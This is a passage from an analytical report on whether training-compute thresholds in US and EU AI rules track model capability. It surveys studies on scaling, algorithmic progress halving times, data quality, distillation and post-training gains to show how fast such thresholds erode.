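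Training compute predicts performance on some tasks much better than on others. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports controlled training runs in which scores on eight of eleven benchmarks rose clearly as compute increased from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. At the top of that range, the models still scored only 50.8 per cent on WinoGrande, where chance is 50, and their BoolQ scores had fallen. Chinchilla, trained with almost 6,000 times as much compute as the top of that range, did well on both. Models acquired the two skills somewhere between those levels of compute, but the smooth fall in loss could not have been used to predict where.

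Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, made the difficulty of predicting capabilities from compute central to her critique of thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She points out that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold for loss, but that results for specific tasks are often inconsistent. Some skills scale regularly, such as code generation, which has followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute. Others improve erratically, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 models. Lawmakers choosing a threshold need forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead, where such curves are least reliable. Hooker concludes that there is little scientific support for sorting models by risk with an exact compute figure alone.

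### Hooker's case that bigger is not reliably better

Hooker also argued that the link between size and ability was weakening. Her examples date from 2022 to 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken all of them. Falcon 180B (180 billion parameters), one of the largest open models of 2023, did worse than Llama 3 8B, Command R 35B and Gemma 27B. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, the best average score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59 per cent to 77.15 per cent in about two years. Over the same period, developers submitted a growing number of large models that scored lower than the best small one.

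Hooker attributes the change to three things that a FLOP count leaves out. The first is data quality. Developers who remove duplicates and poor examples can get the same performance from less training. The second is better training methods. Developers can fine-tune a model on instructions, train it on people's preferences or distil a stronger model into it, all using little compute compared with pretraining. The third is architecture, the design of the network itself, which could cause the most disruption. Convolutional networks transformed image recognition around 2012, and the transformer did the same for language after 2017, leaving predictions based on earlier designs of little use. Hooker expects more such changes because current networks use much of their extra capacity to learn rare patterns inefficiently, and a new architecture could make any existing threshold irrelevant.

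Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) made the same argument to policymakers and added that researchers had found tasks on which models got worse as compute grew. Cohere had an interest in the debate because it develops AI models, including Command R and Aya 23. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of UniLSeg, a specialised model that divides images into labelled regions. It outperformed the general-purpose PaliGemma at this task despite being an order of magnitude smaller.

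These comparisons are based on parameters, however, while the scaling laws are based on operations. Llama 3 8B has about 4 per cent of Falcon 180B's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the 6ND rule, Llama used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. The gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in parameters, but Llama still performed better with less compute. For models trained with Chinchilla's data and methods, the formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon's size and token count (1.88) than for Llama's (1.95). Llama's advantage must therefore have come from things the formula leaves out, such as better data and post-training.

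The leaderboard evidence has another weakness. Hooker compares the best small model at each date with every large one, so a badly trained large model counts as evidence against the importance of size. The comparison shows that compute doesn't guarantee ability. To show that a developer can reach the frontier without much compute, one would have to compare the best small models with the best large ones.

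In its 2024 defence of thresholds, Transformer acknowledged that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones but argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A year later, the pattern looked less consistent. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model. Yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which the article describes as smaller. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

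### What 809 models show

Individual pairs of models can support either side, so a large sample is more informative. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's compute with the 6ND rule and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They then ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. It split the scores into four parts:

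- **Compute:** the effect of more training operations.
- **Shared progress:** improvements available to all developers, estimated from the period in which a model came out.
- **Developer technique:** the lasting advantage of a particular company, which the title calls secret sauce.
- **Model-specific factors:** everything left over, such as fine-tuning choices, specialisation and luck.

Tenfold more compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50 per cent to 69 per cent. But compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores across the whole sample. Model-specific factors accounted for 47 per cent, developer technique for about 14 per cent, and shared progress for the small remainder. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45 per cent.

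The remaining differences are large when expressed in compute. Shared progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. By comparison, the European and American thresholds differ by only a factor of ten.

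Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to compute. This figure isn't comparable with the 32 per cent, because it is a share of one top model's estimated score, while the 32 per cent is a share of the differences among all the models. The change over time is easier to interpret. The best score rose from 30.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 84.6 per cent for GPT-4.5, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, the scale the regression uses. Compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and developer technique 0.3, while model-specific factors took away 1.3.

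This result depends partly on a rough outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The estimate is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, some 200 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the total. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any models whose figures came from the same source as this estimate, and compute remained the main driver of progress at the frontier.

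The low figure for the whole sample also needs caution. Most of the 809 models are versions that developers made from 211 base models. Versions of the same base usually share one compute figure in the data, so compute cannot explain differences between them. A sample of independently trained models might show a stronger link.

The larger limitation is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data do not include the compute they use to do this. When the ten excluded models were added, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), using data on 179 models, found that every model to set a new high in overall capability after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The best evidence that training compute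 drives frontier progress therefore comes from a type of model that is no longer at the frontier.

### Compute predicts the ceiling better than the score

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well the best models, rather than typical ones, can perform with a given amount of compute. They combined about 5,000 existing sets of results with more than 2,000 new ones, covering models released up to March 2026. For each of six tests, they estimated a ceiling, the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They fitted the ceiling to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

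On four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro, the share of later models that scored below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the expected 98 per cent. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated ceiling on MMLU-Pro was 56 per cent. Before post-training, models trained with more compute often scored lower than models trained with less, but the ceiling after post-training rose far more consistently with compute. Compute therefore predicts what developers could get out of a model better than it predicts how well any one version performs. However, prediction errors, averaged over all six tests, were only about a quarter larger when the ceiling was estimated without compute.

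Mathematics was the clearest exception. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, new models kept scoring above the old ceiling. Zhang and colleagues used the same data to re-examine Hooker's claim about small models. The best score to expect from a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 per cent to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5, but only from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge. Small models have therefore caught up much more in some skills than in others. On both tests, extra parameters made more difference at the end of the period than at the start, contrary to the idea that size is becoming less important.

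On MMLU-Pro, the ceiling for a given number of parameters more than tripled while the ceiling for a given amount of compute barely moved, probably largely because developers now train small models on far more data. Many models with few parameters are therefore trained with a fairly large amount of compute, so the rise of the 13-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence against a compute threshold than against a parameter threshold.

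### Strong within a generation, weak across generations

Hooker and Mertens and colleagues are largely describing different comparisons. Ho and colleagues provide a simple way to see this. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model, without using compute, and then related the score to compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here C is training compute, ln is the natural logarithm, k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's data and methods. Meta used the same data and methods for every model in a Llama family, so b is constant within each family and the larger models score higher. Tenfold more compute added 0.41 to the capability score in the first Llama family, 0.46 in Llama 2 and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The estimated gains are rough because each family has only four models,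 and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the gain was so much lower for Llama 3.1.

The value of b also varies across years and developers, and a model with a better training recipe can match one trained with far more compute. The table gives rough estimates of how often this happens. The calculation assumes that differences in efficiency between models from one developer follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles that Mertens and colleagues found.

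| Two models from the same developer | Chance that the one with more compute scores higher |
|---|---|
| Twice the compute, same period | 63% |
| Ten times the compute, same period | 87% |
| 100 times the compute, same period | 99% |
| Ten times the compute, but from early 2023 against a rival from late 2024 | 56% |

Among models from the same period whose training compute spans a hundredfold range, ranking by compute matches ranking by capability almost perfectly. But when models are released at different times, even less than two years apart, a tenfold compute advantage predicts which is more capable only slightly better than chance. Compute would be an even weaker predictor when comparing models from different developers.

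### A fixed line in a moving field

A legal threshold divides models at a single number, so it often has to separate models trained with similar amounts of compute, and these are the models whose capabilities compute is worst at ranking. For example, if two models were trained with 1.1 × 10^26 and 0.9 × 10^26 operations, on either side of the American threshold, the one trained with more compute would score higher 54 per cent of the time on the assumptions in the table. Compute is much better at distinguishing both from a model trained with 10^24 operations. Regulators can therefore trust a threshold to exclude models far below the frontier of the same year, but should expect it to misclassify many models close to the line.

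The problem gets worse over time. Lawmakers chose their thresholds by looking at the leading models of 2023, and compute predicts capability well within a single generation. But as training methods improve, a fixed threshold means judging new models by the standards of an old generation. On the estimate by Mertens and colleagues, a model trained in late 2024 with 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far below the American threshold of 10^26, would match one trained at that threshold in early 2023.

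The most serious mistake would be to miss a small model with dangerous skills, and the evidence on ceilings suggests that such models are more likely for some skills than for others. Low compute may continue to limit what a model can do on dangerous tasks that depend mainly on broad knowledge, as MMLU-Pro does, but small models may catch up quickly on tasks that depend on the kind of reasoning that competition mathematics requires. Neither Mertens and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested skills such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, which may well require both broad knowledge and reasoning.

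## How fast does algorithmic progress lower the compute needed?

A compute threshold stays fixed until lawmakers change it, even as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress and describe it with three related quantities. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The halving time is how long better methods take to cut that compute in half. Effective compute is a model's actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. It estimates how much compute the older methods would have needed to produce an equally good model.

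Published estimates of how long algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for a given level of language model performance range from about two months to more than a year. Over the three years since the first legal threshold, the estimated reduction in compute is tens of thousands of times larger at the fastest rate than at the slowest.

### The erosion formula

With a constant halving time, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance follows a simple curve:

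C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

C₀ is the compute needed at the start, t is the time since then and h is the halving time. The estimate of h that policy papers use most comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which puts it at about 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold in October 2023. By December 2026, 37 months later, an 8-month halving time would have halved the compute needed 4.6 times, reducing it by a factor of about 25. Performance that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would then take about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25. It would take about 6 × 10^23 with a halving time of 5 months, and about 1.6 × 10^25 with one of 14 months.

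The compute needed falls tenfold in 3.3 halving times. At the central estimate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would therefore have fallen below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in January 2026. The fast end of the range puts this date at March 2025, and the slow end puts it at September 2027. A developer that uses 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 has as much effective compute as one that used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in October 2023.

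The formula assumes that methods improve at a steady rate that is the same for every ability and model size. Its starting point is also hypothetical, because no publicly known model had used 10^26 FLOP by October 2023. Most disputes in this field are about whether these assumptions hold.

### The first measurements, in image recognition

The simplest method is to fix a performance standard and measure how much compute each new design needs to meet it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. They re-implemented popular open-source designs and recorded how much compute each took to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about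 every 16 months. Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

This result does not rely on a statistical model, but it covers only one task and one performance standard, which was already undemanding by 2019. The pace was different in translation from English to French, where Hernandez and Brown found that a transformer from 2017 matched a model from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months. They expected similar rates only on similar tasks, in areas with comparable investment and clear progress.

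In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu used a different method to study image recognition. They fitted a formula, modelled on scaling laws, to published results, relating performance to compute, data and date. Their central estimate was that the compute needed halved every 9 months, almost twice as fast as the earlier estimate. The 95 per cent interval, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives as 4 to 25 months, includes both estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that better algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement in performance, and extra compute for 30 to 55 per cent.

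### Where the 5-to-14-month range comes from

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They gathered results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves, which gave them 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well a model predicted the next token in two sets of Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

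They started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter (N) and training token (D) count for more as methods improved:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year in which a model appeared, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates of improvement in the use of parameters and data. Fitting the formula to the 231 models gives both rates. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up:

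1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Here T_N and T_D are the doubling times of effective parameters and effective data, and T_C is the doubling time of effective compute, which equals the halving time of the compute needed. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3. They tried about 90 versions, and pooling the ten best gave a central estimate of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The interval widened again when they updated the data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 survey of the evidence for Epoch AI, the research group behind the 2024 study, gives the revised interval as 1.5-fold to 64-fold savings in compute a year, which correspond to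 halving times of 20 months and 2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which is close to the preferred version's original interval.

Extending the trend backwards implies that algorithms improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so compute contributed more than algorithms did. However, no pair of models in the data shows a compute saving close to 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that their work is not compelling evidence that a developer could make a very small model match a very large one by using every modern technique.

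The data also make it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. Developers introduced better algorithms and bigger models at the same time, and those with the best methods often had the most compute. In 2025, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate too high or too low. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

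### Looking for the gains in experiments

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) looked for the improvements that would account for a thousands-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The researchers trained small language models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the baseline, because the improvements overlapped.

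The baseline was an LSTM, the network design that language researchers mostly used before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, 1.9 is the part no model can remove, C is compute and A is a constant. The exponent α, which sets how quickly extra compute reduces the loss, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. A transformer with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements reduced the compute needed by almost the same factor at every scale.

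Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data, whose advantage also depends on scale, reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted by another 2.6. Together these reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023, which means it halved every 11 months.

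These figures assume that the curve holds for another five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM experiments, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With a less careful way of varying the gap, it ranged from 17 to more than two million. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's advantage at only 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Their formula treated that advantage as nearly constant across scales, so the two papers disagree about whether it changes with scale, which the experiments were meant to test.

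For a legal threshold, the dates of major algorithmic improvements matter as much as their size. Developers were already using the transformer (2017) and the Chinchilla rule (2022) when the order came out in October 2023, so neither can weaken its fixed threshold of 10^26 any further. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the 8-month halving time measured up to 2023 can continue only if developers keep finding improvements of similar importance.

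The choice of baseline can determine whether a measurement shows any progress. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need about half the compute of ordinary transformers at any size. If a company trains a larger one every year, the saving over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so the measured rate of progress is zero. The same models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63 per cent a year, because transformers gain more than LSTMs from added compute.

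Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, thinks this problem is smaller in practice. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, against their own recent methods. He illustrates the effect with invented numbers for a longer gap of one year. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and another with 3 × 10^25 in the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new methods appear to cut the compute needed by a factor of just over 3. With only 10^25 FLOP, the new methods would have cut it by a factor of 2.5. The bias is modest over one year and should be smaller still over a few months, but estimates that span 2012 to 2023 also reflect more than a decade of growth in compute.

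### Faster estimates from newer benchmarks

The newer studies measure abilities instead of loss on Wikipedia, and they find faster rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated its rate from the rise in its combined capability score. Converting a rise due to better methods into an equivalent amount of compute requires knowing how much more compute would have produced the same rise. The result depends on the model family used for the conversion, because ten times more compute raised the score much more in the Llama 2 family than in Llama 3.1. A 0.36-point gain from better methods would equal about 6 times the compute based on Llama 2 and about 19 times based on Llama 3.1.

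The study's main result was that the compute needed fell 6-fold a year, with intervals from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the family. A simpler regression gave 20-fold. Direct comparisons of models that reached the same score at different dates centred on 10-fold, with individual cases ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

The highest of the prominent estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that advocates strict limits on advanced AI. For each of several scores, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. A subjectively weighted average of the slopes gives a 60-fold reduction a year, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The median slope gives a 16-fold reduction a year. In the paper's online discussion,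 the author preferred the median because a few outliers have less influence on it.

In one extreme outlier, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. This gap is much more likely to reflect differences in the two companies' skill or priorities than a monthly trend, which would reduce the compute needed 244-million-fold in a year.

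Ho's best guess in early 2026 was that algorithmic progress, including post-training, cuts the compute needed 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though he had little confidence in this estimate. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which Ho finds hard to believe because the two designs are not that different. A more direct comparison, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, supports a slower rate. The two models used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored far higher on MMLU, and Epoch AI calculates that this corresponds to 2-fold to 5-fold savings a year.

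Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. The MIRI estimate concerns catching up, meaning how little compute later developers need to reproduce an ability that a leading model already has. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that algorithmic progress may be faster for catching up than for extending what the best models can do. Catching up is the relevant kind of progress if the worry is that a model below the threshold will match an ability first seen above it.

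The best evidence for a slow rate comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the best scores attainable with a fixed amount of pretraining compute hardly changed on four of six tests. If each unit of compute yielded several times more ability every year, those scores should have risen steadily. However, Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 in less than two years on MMLU-Pro, one of those four tests. The two results are compatible if ordinary developers were catching up with the best existing practice while the best practice improved more slowly. In that case, the number of capable models below a threshold would still grow quickly.

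### What the gains consist of

Algorithmic progress includes changes to a model's architecture, the optimiser and other components of training, the recipe (such as the balance between parameters and data), and the data itself. The term is a little misleading, since much of the progress appears to come from data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text to represent the practice of each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. This is equivalent to a factor of 1.9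 a year, or a halving every 13 months.

In 2019 the training data were about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025 public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Private developers also use synthetic data, which is written by models. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers increasingly design such data to teach the skills that benchmarks test. He compares Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge, so efficiency estimates based on them count the improvement in tested skills without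 subtracting the loss elsewhere.

The table compares the measured savings. Tokenisers are the programs that split text into tokens.

| Change | Kind | Compute saved | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | Architecture | 7.9× to 29× in experiments; 352× extrapolated | Grows with compute |
| Mixture of experts | Architecture | About 2× | Treated as constant |
| Better tokenisers | Data preparation | About 1.7×, very uncertain | Not tested |
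| Chinchilla balance | Training recipe | 3.7× at 2023 budgets | Grows with compute |
| Optimiser, normalisation and other components | Optimisation and architecture | Mostly under 2× each | Roughly constant |
| Public data, 2019 to 2025 | Data | 12× at 10^19 FLOP | May shrink for large models |
| Public model recipes, 2019 to 2025 | Architecture, optimisation and recipe | 3.7× at 10^19 FLOP | May grow with compute |

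Distillation is a special case. DistilBERT, an early example distilled from the language model BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with about 3 per cent as much training compute. There is no saving if one also counts the compute used to train BERT. Distillation cannot take a developer beyond the abilities of the models it learns from, but it can spread those abilities to models far below any threshold.

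### Do small developers benefit?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if the largest gains appear only at large scale, better algorithms help the biggest companies most. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give over ten years.

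This gives a regulator who relies on thresholds only limited reassurance, because the "small" runs are tiny. An H100 chip can perform 10^16 FLOP in less than a minute. The developers who matter for a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP have enough compute for runs of 10^23 or 10^24, ten million times as much or more. At that scale, a transformer already has most of the advantage that Gundlach and colleagues describe. Scale-dependence therefore protects a threshold much better against hobbyists than against a funded start-up.

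Better data may help smaller models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model gains a lot from careful data selection because it has little capacity to waste, while a large model can train on much mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Mertens and colleagues likewise found that industry-wide progress and company-specific techniques mattered much more among small, efficient models than among frontier models.

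The bias towards large scale may also arise because developers who expect bigger budgets every year look for methods that work well at those budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if compute stayed scarce, they might instead find better ways to use small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models and has far fewer chips than the leading laboratories, is a recent example. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training run that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the model after pretraining only) with around 50 times less compute. The run used about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $0.5 million. A second run, ten times larger and costing about $4 million, beat every publicly available base model on Magic's tests. Its compute was about a tenth of the EU threshold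 and a hundredth of the American one.

The tests measured how well the models predicted unpublished code, research papers and solutions to mathematical problems. The compute saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 45-fold on research papers but 127-fold on mathematics, so even within one comparison the size of the saving depends heavily on the test material. Because all the models were recent, the result shows how much developers differ in efficiency at one time and doesn't give a yearly rate of progress. It also shows that a small company can be among the most efficient developers.

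### Has progress sped up in 2026?

Nearly all the studies above use models released before 2026. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its own measurements of pretraining progress, which continue into the present, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They give the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki hoped that publishing them would lead developers to adopt a common measure and base shared safety standards on it.

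Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of this calculation.

A plot of loss against date can't separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. If the bend in the plot came mainly from OpenAI using much more compute on each model, it is little evidence about efficiency. If better methods caused a good part of it, the compute needed now halves faster than estimates from the years before 2026 suggest. OpenAI would have to publish the training compute of each model to settle the question.

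### The worked example again, with newer rates

The table repeats the calculation for October 2023 to December 2026 with each of the main estimates. All of them are extrapolations, and the estimates from Ho and colleagues and from Gundlach and colleagues use no data from after 2023.

| Estimate | Saving per year | Halving time | Compute now needed for what took 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8× | 14 months | 1.6 × 10^25 |
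| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9× | 13 months | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 11 months | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8× | 8 months | 4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3× | 5 months | 6 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | 6× | 4.6 months | 4 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess of February 2026 | 10× | 3.6 months | 8 × 10^22 |
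| MIRI, median | 16× | 3 months | 2 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2 months | 3 × 10^20 |

Epoch AI's best guess implies that performance that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 now takes less than 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as its threshold for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. The ends of Ho's 80 per cent interval imply that the same performance now takes 1.2 × 10^25 or 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

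It is hard to believe that the rate in the last row held for three whole years. A single H100 could do 3 × 10^20 operations in about ten days, and even the smaller of Magic's two runs used some 300 times as much. That run matched a leading open model of 2026 with about 10^23 FLOP, which makes the 10-fold rate seem more plausible. The slow rates come from small experiments or from methods that were in use by 2023, and they leave out most of developers' post-training work since then. A halving time of four to eight months seems a reasonable working range for 2023 to 2026, though the evidence doesn't rule out shorter or longer times.

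Even at the slowest rate in the table, 10^26 FLOP now provides about six times as much effective compute as it did when the figure entered American rules. How long a threshold remains useful depends on the rate of progress. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that does 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. Starting from 10^26 in October 2023, the compute needed would fall to that level in late 2033 if it halved every 8 months, but in spring 2028 if it fell 10-fold a year. Whether lawmakers should lower their thresholds in response depends on what the thresholds are for.

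### Cheaper to run is not the same as cheaper to train

The price of using AI has been falling even faster than the compute needed for training, by most estimates, and people often confuse the two. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

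Some of this fall comes from cheaper hardware. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, chips account for a factor of about 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of about 9 comes from everything else, including smaller models, more efficient ways to run them, and competition. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability.

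*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove these influences by looking only at models with downloadable weights, which many companies can compete to host, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It found a gain of about 3-fold a year in the efficiency of running models. That this almost equals the 2024 estimate for training is mostly a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, points out that the two figures measure different things, and attributes most of the gain in running costs to distillation.

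Running costs can fall while training compute rises. For example, a developer can train a small model such as Llama 3 8B on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which lowers the price but moves the model closer to the legal threshold. A 13-fold fall in price therefore can't be treated as a fall in training compute in the erosion formula.

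## What about compute that a threshold does not count?

Pretraining is only one source of a model's ability. A developer can train a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning, or train a small model on a strong model's outputs. Users can let a model reason for longer, run many copies of it or connect it to other software without changing its weights. Most of these methods take compute, but a count of one model's training operations includes little or none of it.

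### What post-training improvements were worth in 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the improved model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to get the same score. A gain of 5 means the improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with five times as much compute. The table gives some of their estimates.

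| Source of ability | Where the compute goes | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Post-training | InstructGPT, tuned to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests | 0.3% of training compute |
| Longer reasoning | Each answer | Asking a model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times the running cost |
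| Many samples | Each answer, plus a little training | A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% of training compute; 200 times the running cost |
| Agents | Each task | LATS, a program that runs a model as an agent | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times the running cost |
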